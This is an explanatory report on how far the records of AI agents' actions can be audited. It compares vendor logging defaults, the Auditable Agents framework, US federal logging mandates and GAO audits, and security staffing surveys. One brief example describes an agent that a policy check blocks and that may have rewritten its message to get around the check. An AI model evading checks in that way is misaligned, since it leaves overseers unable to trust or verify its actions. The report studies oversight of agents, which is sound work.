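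Copilot Studio has the opposite default for administrative events, which Microsoft logs automatically. That helps a retailer that never looks at its settings, but Datadog found that it does not guarantee that the entries appear. Defaults for recording the agent's own work also vary. Microsoft's agent for investigating faults in cloud systems automatically logs the input and output of every tool call, while Cowork's event export provides metadata by default. A deployer therefore has to check each product separately, even when it buys several from the same company.

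### The price of better logs

Some companies charge more for plans with better logs, so customers on cheaper plans may be unable to discover a problem. In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email in accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that the State Department had discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through a log that records access to individual emails. The department had that log because it paid for one of Microsoft's more expensive licenses. Customers with cheaper licenses did not get the log, so they could not have found the same evidence in their own records.

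In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would give customers with standard licenses more detailed logs at no extra charge, and keep standard logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. Federal agencies received the change in February 2024. The case shows that a vendor can change its pricing under pressure, but the pressure may come only after a serious incident.

Cowork's records also depend on the plan. Anthropic offers event export on both its Team and Enterprise plans, but session records only on Enterprise. It excludes public sector organizations on that plan, according to its *Access the Compliance API*. The Team plan is for 2 to 150 people and costs $20 per person per month, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, so many small deployers are likely to choose it. Since February 2026 any organization has been able to buy the Enterprise plan online, so a small retailer can get session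 records by changing plans.

If the retailer stays on the Team plan, it can still turn on content capture to get prompts, replies and shortened versions of tool inputs from sessions that employees start in the desktop app. For tool results, Cowork exports only metadata, such as their size and whether the call succeeded. The retailer could see that the agent had requested an $84 refund, but not the data that the order system had returned about the lamp. If the agent refunded the wrong amount because the order system supplied the wrong price, the retailer would need that system's records to find out.

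### Measuring whether records are good enough

Even when a product logs every action, an auditor may be unable to reach a conclusion. In *Auditable Agents* (April 2026), Nian and colleagues suggest ways to measure each of their five conditions for an audit, which they call dimensions. They write the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), with one element for each row of this table, in the same order.

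| Dimension | What the auditor needs to know | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context | Share of the stages of a task in the record, including retries, approvals and handoffs |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the rules | Share of rules that the record can decide |
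| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain from the user to the final tool |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is genuine | Four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

The two measures of action recoverability can differ a lot. If the retailer's agent makes 40 refunds and all 40 appear in the log, coverage is 100%. But if the retailer needs five fields to reconstruct a refund (the tool, user, time, amount and order number) and the log has only the first three, fidelity is 60%. A vendor that advertises complete logging might be referring only to coverage.

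Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log includes only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

Under the paper's definition, a system is auditable only if it reaches a minimum score on every dimension. Deployers have to choose those minimums without guidance from the paper. The framework is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a product's records than for certifying the product.

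For example, to check the $50 refund rule in Cowork, a retailer would need a separate record of the supervisor's decision. The session record contains the amount, and the event export shows whether a person approved the action. A retailer on the Enterprise plan can match the two using the user's account identifier and the time. But the rule requires a supervisor's approval, and the approval in the export comes from Maria, the person using the agent.

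Nian and colleagues also used Agent Audit, a program that checks code for security weaknesses without running it, on six open-source agent projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 findings, rated 269 of them (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest tier of confidence. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

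These numbers are weak evidence of how many agents keep adequate logs. Nian and colleagues argue that software with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but a project could have that weakness and still log every action. Some of the six are also research projects rather than office products, including a benchmark for machine learning experiments and a simulator of human behavior. The scan supports the narrower claim that popular agent code often lacks basic protections, including some that reliable records depend on.

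Their evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, their program for checking tool calls, also writes a signed and hash-chained record of each call, which meets the highest of their four levels of integrity. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which would lengthen a task with 200 tool calls by about 1.7 seconds. The delay stayed within 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of 1,000 consecutive calls. Vendors therefore have little reason to omit good records for the sake of speed. Aegis is weaker at establishing responsibility, because it records which component made a call but often not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

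Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all the tools in these tests, examined no commercial products, and never carried out a complete audit of a working system. Their results show that better records are technically feasible, but not that deployers can buy products that produce them.

### The case for optimism

Agents act through software that can copy each request, so a deployer can record an agent's work more fully than a person's. If an employee decides on a refund after a phone call, the payment system records the amount, but probably nothing records what the customer said or which other options the employee considered. If an agent handles the same complaint in writing, the session record can include the complaint, every system the agent consulted and each reply.

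Vendors have also closed gaps quickly. Microsoft fixed the missing Copilot Studio events about a month after Datadog's report, though two of them later became unreliable. Anthropic at first advised against using Cowork for regulated work, but less than five months later it offered session records. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, dozens of security companies have connected their products to the Compliance API, so larger deployers can often send the records to software their staff already use.

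This is a strong argument that recording will keep improving for established products. It is weaker for new ones, because vendors often release an agent before its records are ready. Anthropic made its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, available to all paying customers in December 2025. Session records for it became available nine months later, in September 2026, and are still in beta. A deployer that adopts each new agent at launch could have incomplete records for some part of its work most of the time, even if the vendor eventually closes every gap.

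Deployers can find some of the gaps themselves. Datadog's original test needed one new agent, a few changed settings and a day's wait. A retailer could run a similar check with a small test refund, confirming that each expected log entry appears and contains the amount. Repeating the test after major updates would quickly reveal an export that had stopped including refund amounts, though it would miss some intermittent faults.

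## Government audits of a logging mandate

In 2021 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to log activity on their computer systems thoroughly and gave them two years. Most missed the deadline by a wide margin. The order concerned ordinary computer systems, not AI agents, but the results are useful evidence because an outside auditor checked 23 large organizations against the same detailed rules.

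### The 2021 mandate

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, issued the order after an attack on SolarWinds, a company whose software many agencies used to manage their networks. The order is memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), by Young, then OMB's acting director. Young wanted each agency's main security operations center to see logs from the whole agency, including those from cloud services that other companies ran for it.

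M-21-31 sorted logs into four levels of criticality, depending on how useful they are for detecting threats, and placed agencies in four tiers:

| Tier | Rating | Logs the agency must keep | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not effective | Falls short on the most critical logs | None |
| 1 | Basic | All of the most critical logs | August 27, 2022 |
| 2 | Intermediate | Also the logs at the next two levels | February 27, 2023 |
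| 3 | Advanced | All required logs | August 27, 2023 |

The requirements applied to "the agency and all of its components", so one lagging bureau could keep a whole department at "not effective".

The list of required logs ran to about 30 pages. It included obvious items, such as logins and account changes, but also the battery status of phones and changes to spam filter dictionaries. Nearly half of the list was at the most critical level, so even the basic tier required a lot of logging.

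Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can use them easily, and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. The 30-month total is five times the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems. Agencies had to keep full packet captures, which copy everything that crosses a network, for at least 72 hours.

The mandate also required agencies to protect logs from tampering and send an alert if logging stopped unexpectedly. A similar alert would help a retailer whose Cowork export had failed without showing an error. At the advanced tier, agencies needed software to check every account, including those that programs use, for unusual behavior, and security staff had to monitor its findings. But Young did not set staffing levels or a fixed time limit for reviewing an alert.

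### The audit

*Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, assesses 23 large civilian agencies. It leaves out the Defense Department because the rules did not apply to it. From January 2022 to December 2023, GAO sent agencies a questionnaire about how they prepared for incidents, read their plans and self-assessments of logging gaps, and interviewed officials.

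GAO does not describe testing the logs themselves, so its results depend heavily on what agencies reported. This matters most for the agencies that did well, because they might have rated themselves too highly if their logs had gaps they didn't know about. Datadog's test of Copilot Studio showed that a log can omit events that its documentation lists. The reported failures are more credible, since agencies had little reason to invent them.

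In August 2023, when every agency should have reached the advanced tier, only three had. None was at the intermediate tier, three were at basic, and 17 were at "not effective". The 17 included the Departments of Justice, the Treasury and Homeland Security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which was responsible for helping the others comply, is part of Homeland Security.

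The lowest rating, "not effective", covered a wide range of progress. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98% of the requirements for the basic tier, but it still received this rating. The audit does not give this percentage for each agency, so some of the other 16 may have been almost as far along, and others may have barely started.

The tiers also measured only logging, which is one part of how well an agency handles security problems. For fiscal year 2022, inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs) rated each agency's ability to respond to incidents on a scale of 1 to 5. The Justice Department scored 5, although it was in the "not effective" tier for logging in August 2023. None of the three agencies at the advanced tier scored above 4. An agency can apparently have good procedures for responding to incidents without meeting the logging mandate, though it may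 still miss incidents that its logs do not record.

The three successful agencies were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work they had begun before the mandate. Agriculture had been combining its security operations centers under an earlier OMB order, and the Small Business Administration had been streamlining its security services. The National Science Foundation credited close work with its SIEM supplier and a better license. Three cases are too few to prove what works, but they suggest that two years was long enough mainly for agencies with a head start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also small but was at the "not effective" level, so small size alone does not explain the result.

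### Why most agencies fell short

GAO names three main challenges: a lack of staff, technical problems with logging, and limits on sharing information about threats. These cover incident response as a whole, and the sharing of threat information has little to do with logging. The audit also counts how many of the 23 agencies described particular obstacles to meeting the logging rules:

| Obstacle | Agencies |
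|---|---|
| Funding or other resources | 17 |
| Storage capacity | 17 |
| Gaps in technology, or old or complex systems | 12 |
| Staffing | 8 |

Storage was a problem because the rules required agencies to keep more data for longer. One agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and kept them for a year. An official there expected the agency to need 70 terabytes a day to comply. If the agency kept all of that for 30 months, it would hold 25 times as much data as before. The figure could be lower because the agency could delete packet captures after 72 hours.

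Another agency already collected over 13 billion log entries a day, or about 150,000 a second. People can read only a tiny fraction of these, so the value of the rest depends on software that can search them and raise useful alerts.

Officials told GAO that the two-year schedule made it difficult to secure funding for staff, licenses and tools. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years to meet the mandate's tiers unless it got enough extra money for contractors.

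Fewer agencies mentioned staffing, perhaps because they were still trying to collect the logs and had not yet had to use them. One official expected to need a team three times as large to store and analyze the extra data. When the auditors asked about incident response more generally, 16 of 24 agencies (this count includes the Defense Department) wanted more staff, and six had unfilled jobs in their security operations centers.

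Agencies also had to wait for detailed advice on which logs to collect first. CISA held a workshop on the rules in September 2021 but did not publish its guidance on priorities until December 2022, four months after the deadline for the basic tier. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) describes an ordered list of events to capture, starting with changes to accounts and credentials. CISA also acknowledged "technical and operational obstacles" to storing 72 hours of packet capture. The original list started with the same account and credential events, but it gave so many logs its top rating that agencies had little guidance on what to collect next.

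### Recommendations still open in 2026

GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements. It dropped a twentieth recommendation, to the US Agency for International Development, because that agency's inspector general had already made the same one. Sixteen of the 19 agencies agreed, and three neither agreed nor disagreed.

All 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026, almost three years after the deadline. According to GAO, each agency "had not provided sufficient evidence" to close its recommendation. The agencies may still have made progress, because each recommendation asked for full implementation. It would stay open for an agency that had finished 98% of the work, or for one that had finished all of it but had not yet proved this to the auditors. GAO's checks can also take time. CISA reported in September 2024 that it had carried out a separate recommendation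 about its incident response guide, and GAO confirmed this in fiscal year 2025.

Still, the agencies have done poorly, even by their own forecasts. The Environmental Protection Agency expected to complete the requirements by August 15, 2024, and the Department of Labor by September 30, 2024. By May 2026, neither had shown that it had done so. The Department of Energy set itself a deadline of 2028, and committed to meeting the requirements only "where technically feasible".

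OMB withdrew the mandate that month, so no one will learn how many agencies would eventually have complied. GAO plans to check the agencies against the mandate's replacement.

### The 2026 replacement

OMB director Vought issued the new memorandum, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), on May 22. He credits the old mandate with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but writes that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data with no clear use, "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Federal News Network adds that the data became expensive to maintain and that agencies needed new, more advanced tools to understand it.

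Vought gives no cost figures, and a new administration may be quick to find fault with its predecessor's rules. However, the auditors documented the same problems with money and storage in 2023, under the administration that wrote those rules. Vought's judgment also covers only some of the requirements, so it is not evidence that thorough logging is impossible.

M-26-14 asks agencies to organize their logging around two objectives:

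- Continuous event monitoring means watching activity in real time, flagging anything unusual and responding promptly.
- Threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics means working out what happened after a known or suspected intrusion, and recovering from it.

These objectives match two uses of logs in the refund example, finding harm quickly and reconstructing events later. Both apply to systems that other companies run for an agency, so an agency that buys a hosted product still has the duty.

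The memorandum replaces the 30-page list with 11 activities that the logs must support. For example, the logs must let investigators determine which identity performed an operation, which items someone viewed, changed or destroyed, and how much data an incident affected. Vought mentions AI as a tool for attackers and for analyzing logs, but sets no separate rules for recording what AI agents do. The general rules would still apply to an AI agent's actions inside an agency's systems, so they would cover a file the agent deleted, but they do not specifically require a record of the prompt that led to the deletion.

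Agencies can also delete logs sooner. The old mandate required them to keep most logs for 30 months. Now they must keep logs searchable, meaning ready for immediate use, for at least six months. Logs must remain retrievable for a year, but retrieving them can take extra steps, such as moving data out of an archive.

### How the new scoring works

M-26-14 scores each system from level 0 (ineffective) to level 4 (optimal) on five elements. Agencies must reach the first three levels by set dates:

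| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the system's equipment in a central inventory | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of the inventory with usable logs | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of the baseline logging requirements with useful alerts | Below 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% |
| Retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 |
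| Protection of logs | Stored | Encrypted in storage | Also encrypted in transit, with regular checks for changes |

A system's overall level is its lowest score on any element. If a system reaches level 3 on four elements but has useful alerts for only 60% of the baseline requirements, it is at level 2 overall. This rule is sensible because the elements depend on each other; for example, perfect retention does not make up for half of the equipment producing no logs.

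The old mandate applied a similar rule to whole agencies, but M-26-14 applies it to each system, and agencies report the share of their systems at each level. An agency with 98 systems at level 3 and two at level 0 would report those numbers instead of a single rating of "not effective". If OMB published the figures, Congress and the public could distinguish an agency that had nearly finished from one that had barely begun. Those two systems could still cause the agency to miss a deadline, since it must reach the required level on every element.

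The memorandum's baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but the model's scoring requires only three months at level 3 and doesn't require six until level 4. The baseline still applies, so an agency could score at level 3 while breaking the retention rule.

The model covers review more fully than the old tiers did, because it measures alerts and requires agencies to evaluate and adjust them from level 2 onward. Like the old mandate, though, it does not measure how quickly anyone reads alerts or whether there are enough people to read them.

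### Deadlines and CISA's reference architecture

The deadlines run from August 20, 2026, when CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to designing logging systems. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, writes that the guide covers identity, networks, applications, cloud services and other areas, and that CISA supplied a template for agencies' plans.

| Date | What agencies must do |
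|---|---|
| November 18, 2026 | Submit a logging plan to OMB and CISA |
| December 18, 2026 | Reach level 1 |
| February 16, 2027 | Reach level 2 |
| July 6, 2027 | Reach level 3 |

As of early December, neither OMB nor CISA appears to have announced how many agencies submitted their plans on time. The level 1 deadline is less than two weeks away, so no results yet show whether the new approach works better.

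The schedule is also tighter than the previous one, which agencies struggled to meet. They have about 13 months from the date of the memorandum to reach level 3, compared with two years to reach the old advanced tier. Agencies told the auditors that two years was too short to secure funding. The new rules require less, and agencies can build on their existing work, but they have little time to bring systems that still lack basic logging up to level 3.

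CISA's guide stresses the usability of logs more than their quantity. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a connected log source can be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. The guide also advises against keeping the only lasting copy of the logs in the SIEM, the platform that analyzes them, because sending everything there becomes expensive as volume grows and the platform may alter incoming data. CISA allows agencies to use AI to sort alerts and investigate, but wants them to keep the original records and have people review actions with serious legal, operational or privacy consequences.

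### Incomplete inventories

An organization needs to know which systems it has to tell what share of them it logs. M-26-14 measures log coverage as a share of the equipment in the inventory, not of all equipment. At level 3, a system needs 90% of its equipment in the inventory and usable logs from 90% of that, so as little as 81% of its equipment might have usable logs. At level 1, the figure could be as low as 35%.

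Even these percentages are accurate only if the agency knows the true total. Vought suggests that agencies check their coverage with data from Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a CISA program that finds and monitors the equipment on agency networks. The program began in 2012 and is estimated to cost about $10 billion through 2031.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) assesses that program, using documents, interviews and a survey of the same 23 agencies. Sixteen agencies reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as the same device appearing more than once, and 20 reported problems with combining data or with data quality. Seven had to correct data by hand for their annual security reports, and three of those said they had to do so every time. The program was particularly weak on cloud services, and five agencies found that it did not help them manage these at all.

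The survey shows that most agencies still lacked a clean list of devices after 13 years of central funding and tools. It does not establish how many devices were missing, and duplicates, unlike omissions, make an inventory's total too high. Even so, 22 of the 23 agencies said the program had helped reduce their exposure to attack.

AI agents may be harder to count than hardware. A laptop has a purchase record and a physical location, but an employee can create an agent in Copilot Studio without buying any equipment. A retailer that lists three agents in its inventory when its staff have made ten could report complete logging without knowing about the other seven.

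### How far the findings apply to AI agents

The agencies' failure suggests that private deployers would do worse. The agencies had a binding order, detailed instructions, workshops, free help from CISA and an auditor who published the results. Congress also gave $1 billion to a fund for modernizing government technology, and some of that money went to security projects. A retailer with one IT administrator has none of this. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA is rebuilding after staffing cuts, so the agencies may now have less help.

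However, several of the agencies' problems would affect an ordinary deployer much less. Twelve agencies struggled with technology gaps or old, complex systems, but agent products are new and many can already produce logs. The mandate also covered almost every kind of device and software in organizations with many bureaus, while a deployer might need good records from just one agent and the few systems it uses.

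Storage is also a much smaller problem. If the retailer's agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and each session record takes up 100 kilobytes, the records total 100 megabytes a day, one seventy-thousandth of what the agency with 7 terabytes already collected. A company that runs thousands of agents on long programming tasks would produce far more, but most deployers could afford to store their session records.

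The findings are evidence against broad rules that require organizations to log everything by a fixed date, but they do not show that deployers cannot log what their agents do. The mandate required 30 pages of logs before agencies had worked out which ones they would use, and OMB later withdrew it. A rule that required deployers to keep every prompt, tool call and intermediate step from every agent, whatever the risk, could fail in the same way. The audit cannot show how companies would respond to fines, because GAO can only make recommendations.

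The audit also provides little evidence about review. GAO assessed whether agencies met the logging requirements, not how many alerts their staff read or how many intrusions they caught as a result. *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a breach that the Department of Agriculture, one of the three agencies at the advanced tier in 2023, was dealing with in November 2026. The department's own operations center discovered the breach, and staff took several systems offline. Good logs may have helped, but a security team can also learn of an intruder from a user's complaint or another agency's warning. To judge whether the logging was worth its cost, auditors would need to know how long the intruder had been inside and which record, if any, revealed the intrusion.

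## Surveys of security staffing, applications and agents

Private companies rarely publish audits of their logs, so most evidence about these companies comes from surveys in which staff describe their own organizations. The surveys suggest that a typical security operations center has about ten people, that most small firms do not use security monitoring tools, and that many organizations with AI agents lack a complete list of their agents. The figures on agents are the least reliable, because companies that sell agent security paid for most of those surveys.

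### Staffing of security operations centers

The SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff, runs a yearly survey of people who work in security operations. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common answer to how many people it takes to run a security operations center was 10 full-time staff. About 450 people took part, roughly half from organizations headquartered in the United States. Elastic, which sells SIEM software, sponsored the survey.

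Ten people is the most common answer, not an average, and it may describe a fully staffed center. When Crowley grouped the answers into ranges, the most common size for a fully staffed center was 2 to 10 people, though large multinationals can have hundreds.

In the same survey, 79% of centers operated around the clock. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours, before holidays and sick leave. If all ten people did nothing but watch alerts, about two would be on duty at any moment. But they also investigate incidents, research threats and maintain their tools. On a Sunday night, one analyst might be responsible for the retailer's refund agent and every other system in the company.

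Of the 443 respondents who answered a question about sorting and escalating alerts, 183 (41%) said another company did some or all of this work for their center. An outside analyst can cover the night shift but, like the agent's provider, would know the retailer's rules only if the retailer shared them.

Crowley also found that 42% of centers put all their incoming data into a SIEM, often without a plan for retrieving or managing it, though he gives no figure for how many lacked one. Without a plan, a session record can sit in the SIEM and never be reviewed.

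An EU survey without a vendor sponsor suggests that ten may be a generous estimate even for large organizations. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, presents answers from 1,080 professionals about organizations in critical sectors such as energy and banking, 83% of them large enterprises. The median organization had fewer than ten full-time security staff across all roles, including those who watch alerts. The average was above 20 because a few very large organizations raised it. Security staff made up 10.6% of IT staff, the lowest share since the series began in 2020.

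### What practitioners and leaders report

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) covers 444 practitioners and, in a parallel survey, 69 senior security executives. The report had several sponsors, and Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) page offers it to potential customers.

Practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, but only 14% chose it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. This is weak evidence that staffing is the main obstacle in most security operations centers. Leaders most often named a lack of visibility across the organization (24%, or about 17 people), as SANS Institute (2026) announced in June. Practitioners described the same problem as too many unconnected alerts. Most organizations had the tools but had not integrated them well enough to get a coherent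 picture.

Leaders were more likely than practitioners to say that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff (59% versus 32%). With only 69 leaders, the margin of error on their figure would be about 12 points even in a random sample. The 27-point gap is too large for chance to explain, and SANS has found the gap every year it has asked the question. But the leaders and practitioners may work for different companies, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between employers.

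The disagreement matters to deployers because executives decide whether to adopt an agent and how many people will review its work. If they wrongly think their security team has enough people, they may approve an agent whose logs nobody has time to read.

Existing alerts also come largely from systems that may have no record of what an office agent does. In the 2026 survey, 86% of respondents said they respond to incidents because of alerts from endpoint security software, which runs on laptops and servers. SIEM alerts came second at 78%. If a cloud agent sends a refund request directly to a payment company, the endpoint software on Maria's laptop has nothing to detect. The retailer would need to bring the agent's and the payment company's records into its SIEM.

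AI could help with the reading. In the 2026 survey, 79% of centers used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. That leaves 43% using them informally, about the same as the 40% in 2025. The most common approach (38%) was to use a vendor's tool without customizing it, which would leave out a retailer's own rules.

Using AI also creates some work. In another survey, ISC2 (2026), an association that certifies security professionals, found in July that about two thirds of participants were spending more time deciding when to trust or act on AI output. AI may still save time overall, since an analyst could spend ten minutes checking a summary that would have taken an hour to write.

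The centers' own statistics provide little evidence of whether they have enough capacity. For ten years, SANS respondents have reported the number of incidents they handled more often than any other measure. A center that handled 200 incidents and missed five would report the same number as one that handled 200 and missed 50.

### Skills and hiring

The largest workforce survey suggests that organizations lack particular skills more than they lack people. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) draws on responses from 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers worldwide. Some 34% said their organization had the right number of security staff, up from 30% a year earlier, and another 4% reported a surplus. But 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44%. They most often lacked AI skills (41%).

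In 2025, ISC2 left out its usual estimate of how many more security workers the world needs, because survey respondents had begun to rank a lack of skills above a lack of staff. Of the respondents, 33% said their organization could not afford enough staff, and 29% said it could not afford people with the skills it needed. Even so, 55% agreed that their organization had the resources to deal with security incidents over the next two to three years.

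SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from a separate survey of about 1,000 people, in which 60% of organizations said their teams lacked the right skills. Both surveys' publishers earn money from training or certification, so they benefit if employers think the problem is skills. The finding may still be right, but neither survey tested anyone's skills.

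Data on job advertisements avoid some of the problems of self-report. The recruitment company CyberSN counted 235,786 US cybersecurity postings from January to September 2026, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025 (*Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September*, 2026). The count doesn't show why postings fell. Employers may have needed fewer people, cut their budgets, or expected AI to do some of the work.

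Philippou and colleagues found that 76% of European organizations struggled to attract security staff and 71% struggled to keep them. Over the next year, 33% planned to hire more people, 38% planned to keep the same number, and 24% planned to train existing staff instead. The same report says that 94% of small and medium-sized enterprises and 83% of large ones had trouble attracting staff. Both figures are above the overall 76%, so they cannot describe the same group of respondents. The comparison by size may still be right, but the 94% should be treated with caution.

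### Businesses without a security operations center

Surveys of security operations centers leave out most businesses, because most do not have one. Official statistics cover these businesses better. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) technical report says that many other surveys omit the smallest organizations, which make up the overwhelming majority of businesses. Some also collect answers only online or use only partly representative samples.

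The latest edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, with a sample designed to represent businesses of all sizes. Some of the results bear directly on whether a business could oversee an agent:

- 32% of businesses had used tools designed for security monitoring in the past year.
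- 33% monitored what users did on their systems.
- 29% had a list of their critical assets.
- 25% had a formal plan for responding to incidents.

These averages mostly describe very small firms. Among large businesses, 70% had a list of critical assets and 76% had a formal response plan. Among micro businesses (fewer than ten employees), 21% had such a plan.

In most small firms, the person responsible for security is not a specialist. Ipsos asked to speak to whoever had the most responsibility for cybersecurity. In micro businesses, only 3% of these people worked specifically in IT, and the most common role was chief executive (22%). One micro business owner said they had asked their grandchildren for recommendations. In small businesses, the most common role was general or office manager (26%).

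Many of these firms pay someone else to handle security. External providers did this for 44% of micro businesses, 64% of small ones and 70% of medium-sized ones, but only 42% of large ones, which are more likely to have their own experts. Whether anyone reviews an agent's logs at a small retailer therefore often depends on its IT contractor. A contract for antivirus software and backups probably doesn't include log review.

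About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of that group had security practices for managing the risks of AI, which works out to about 7% of all businesses. The question covered AI of every kind, not just agents, and some of the group had not started using it. The interviews took place a year ago, so AI use has probably grown since.

Many organizations do not keep logs at all. In 2019, 45% of EU enterprises kept log files for analysis after security incidents, according to *ICT security measures taken by vast majority of enterprises in the EU*, from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Spain's statistics office, INE, has reported 37.3% for Spain. It also found that 34% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used a system to detect suspicious activity, compared with 57% of those with 50 to 249 and 82% of larger ones.

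The Eurostat figure is old, and the Spanish one covers a single country. Both may also understate how many records exist, because a shop that uses Stripe and Microsoft 365 has logs of its refunds and emails even if its owner would say it keeps no log files. But an owner who does not know about these logs will not copy them before they expire or check them when an agent makes a mistake.

### Applications and their separate logs

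Agents' actions are harder to review when an organization uses many software-as-a-service (SaaS) applications, because the agents work across them. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Agents worked with SaaS applications in 49% of their organizations and with internal applications or interfaces in 56%, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*.

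Counts of the applications an organization uses depend heavily on the counting method. An IT manager can list only the applications they know about. Telemetry, which is data that software collects automatically, has different limitations depending on its source. Central login records miss applications that employees sign in to separately, and expense records miss free ones. Monitoring employees' browsers finds more, but may count a website that someone visited once as an application.

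Suppose the retailer's IT manager lists 20 applications, but the finance team has also bought an invoicing tool with a company card, and a support employee has added a free translation service. A count based on the manager's list would be 20. Adding the invoicing tool from the expense records would make it 21, and adding the translation service, which would not appear in those records, would make it 22. Companies that sell subscription-management software often publish much larger counts, based on telemetry from their own customers. Those customers may not be typical, because they may have bought the software after losing track of their subscriptions.

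Departments can easily adopt applications without a security check. In the UK survey, only 22% of businesses considered cybersecurity "to a large extent" when buying software, though 69% of large businesses did. Only 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. These figures show that many businesses have no purchasing check that would catch an application adopted without the IT department, but they do not measure how many such applications employees adopted.

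Each additional application adds its own log format. Even in the simple refund example, the agent product writes the time as a date with a time zone, the payment system counts the seconds since 1970, and the mail system writes a date without a time zone. The payment system also records $84 as 8400, in cents. Before a SIEM can compare the three logs, someone has to convert the times and amounts to a common format.

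Each application also has its own administrator and its own limit on how long it keeps records. The head of finance might control the payment account, the support manager the agent, and an IT contractor the mail system. An investigator who needs all three records has to get permission from all three people before any of the records expires. If one of those people has left the company, the retailer may first have to work out who can log in.

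### Unregistered agents

Agents can appear inside applications a company already uses, so a complete list of applications would not show every agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that an agent may be a plugin, a short script or a feature that someone switches on, with no purchase for the IT department to approve.

The main figures on agents come from three online surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance. Strata Identity, Aembit and Token Security each paid for one and helped write its questions, and the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

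| Sponsor | Date of survey | Respondents | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | September–October 2025 | 285 | Software that manages the identities of people and agents |
| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | Access management for agents and other software |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | Software that finds agents and controls their access |

Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in February that only 21% of organizations in the Strata survey kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. This is a demanding standard, so the other 79% had not necessarily lost track of their agents. A retailer with three agents, for example, could keep track of them all in a spreadsheet that it updates every month.

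The Token survey provides more direct evidence. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in April that 82% of respondents' organizations had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. They most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language model platforms (47%), followed by SaaS tools with built-in automation (40%) and developer-created workflows (40%).

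In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. Since 82% had found an unknown agent, and the two figures add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have reported both. The Alliance reasonably treats this as a sign of misplaced confidence, but finding an unknown agent can also be a sign that discovery works. A company that searched thoroughly, found two unknown agents and registered them might then have good reason for confidence. The 18% that found none include organizations that never looked.

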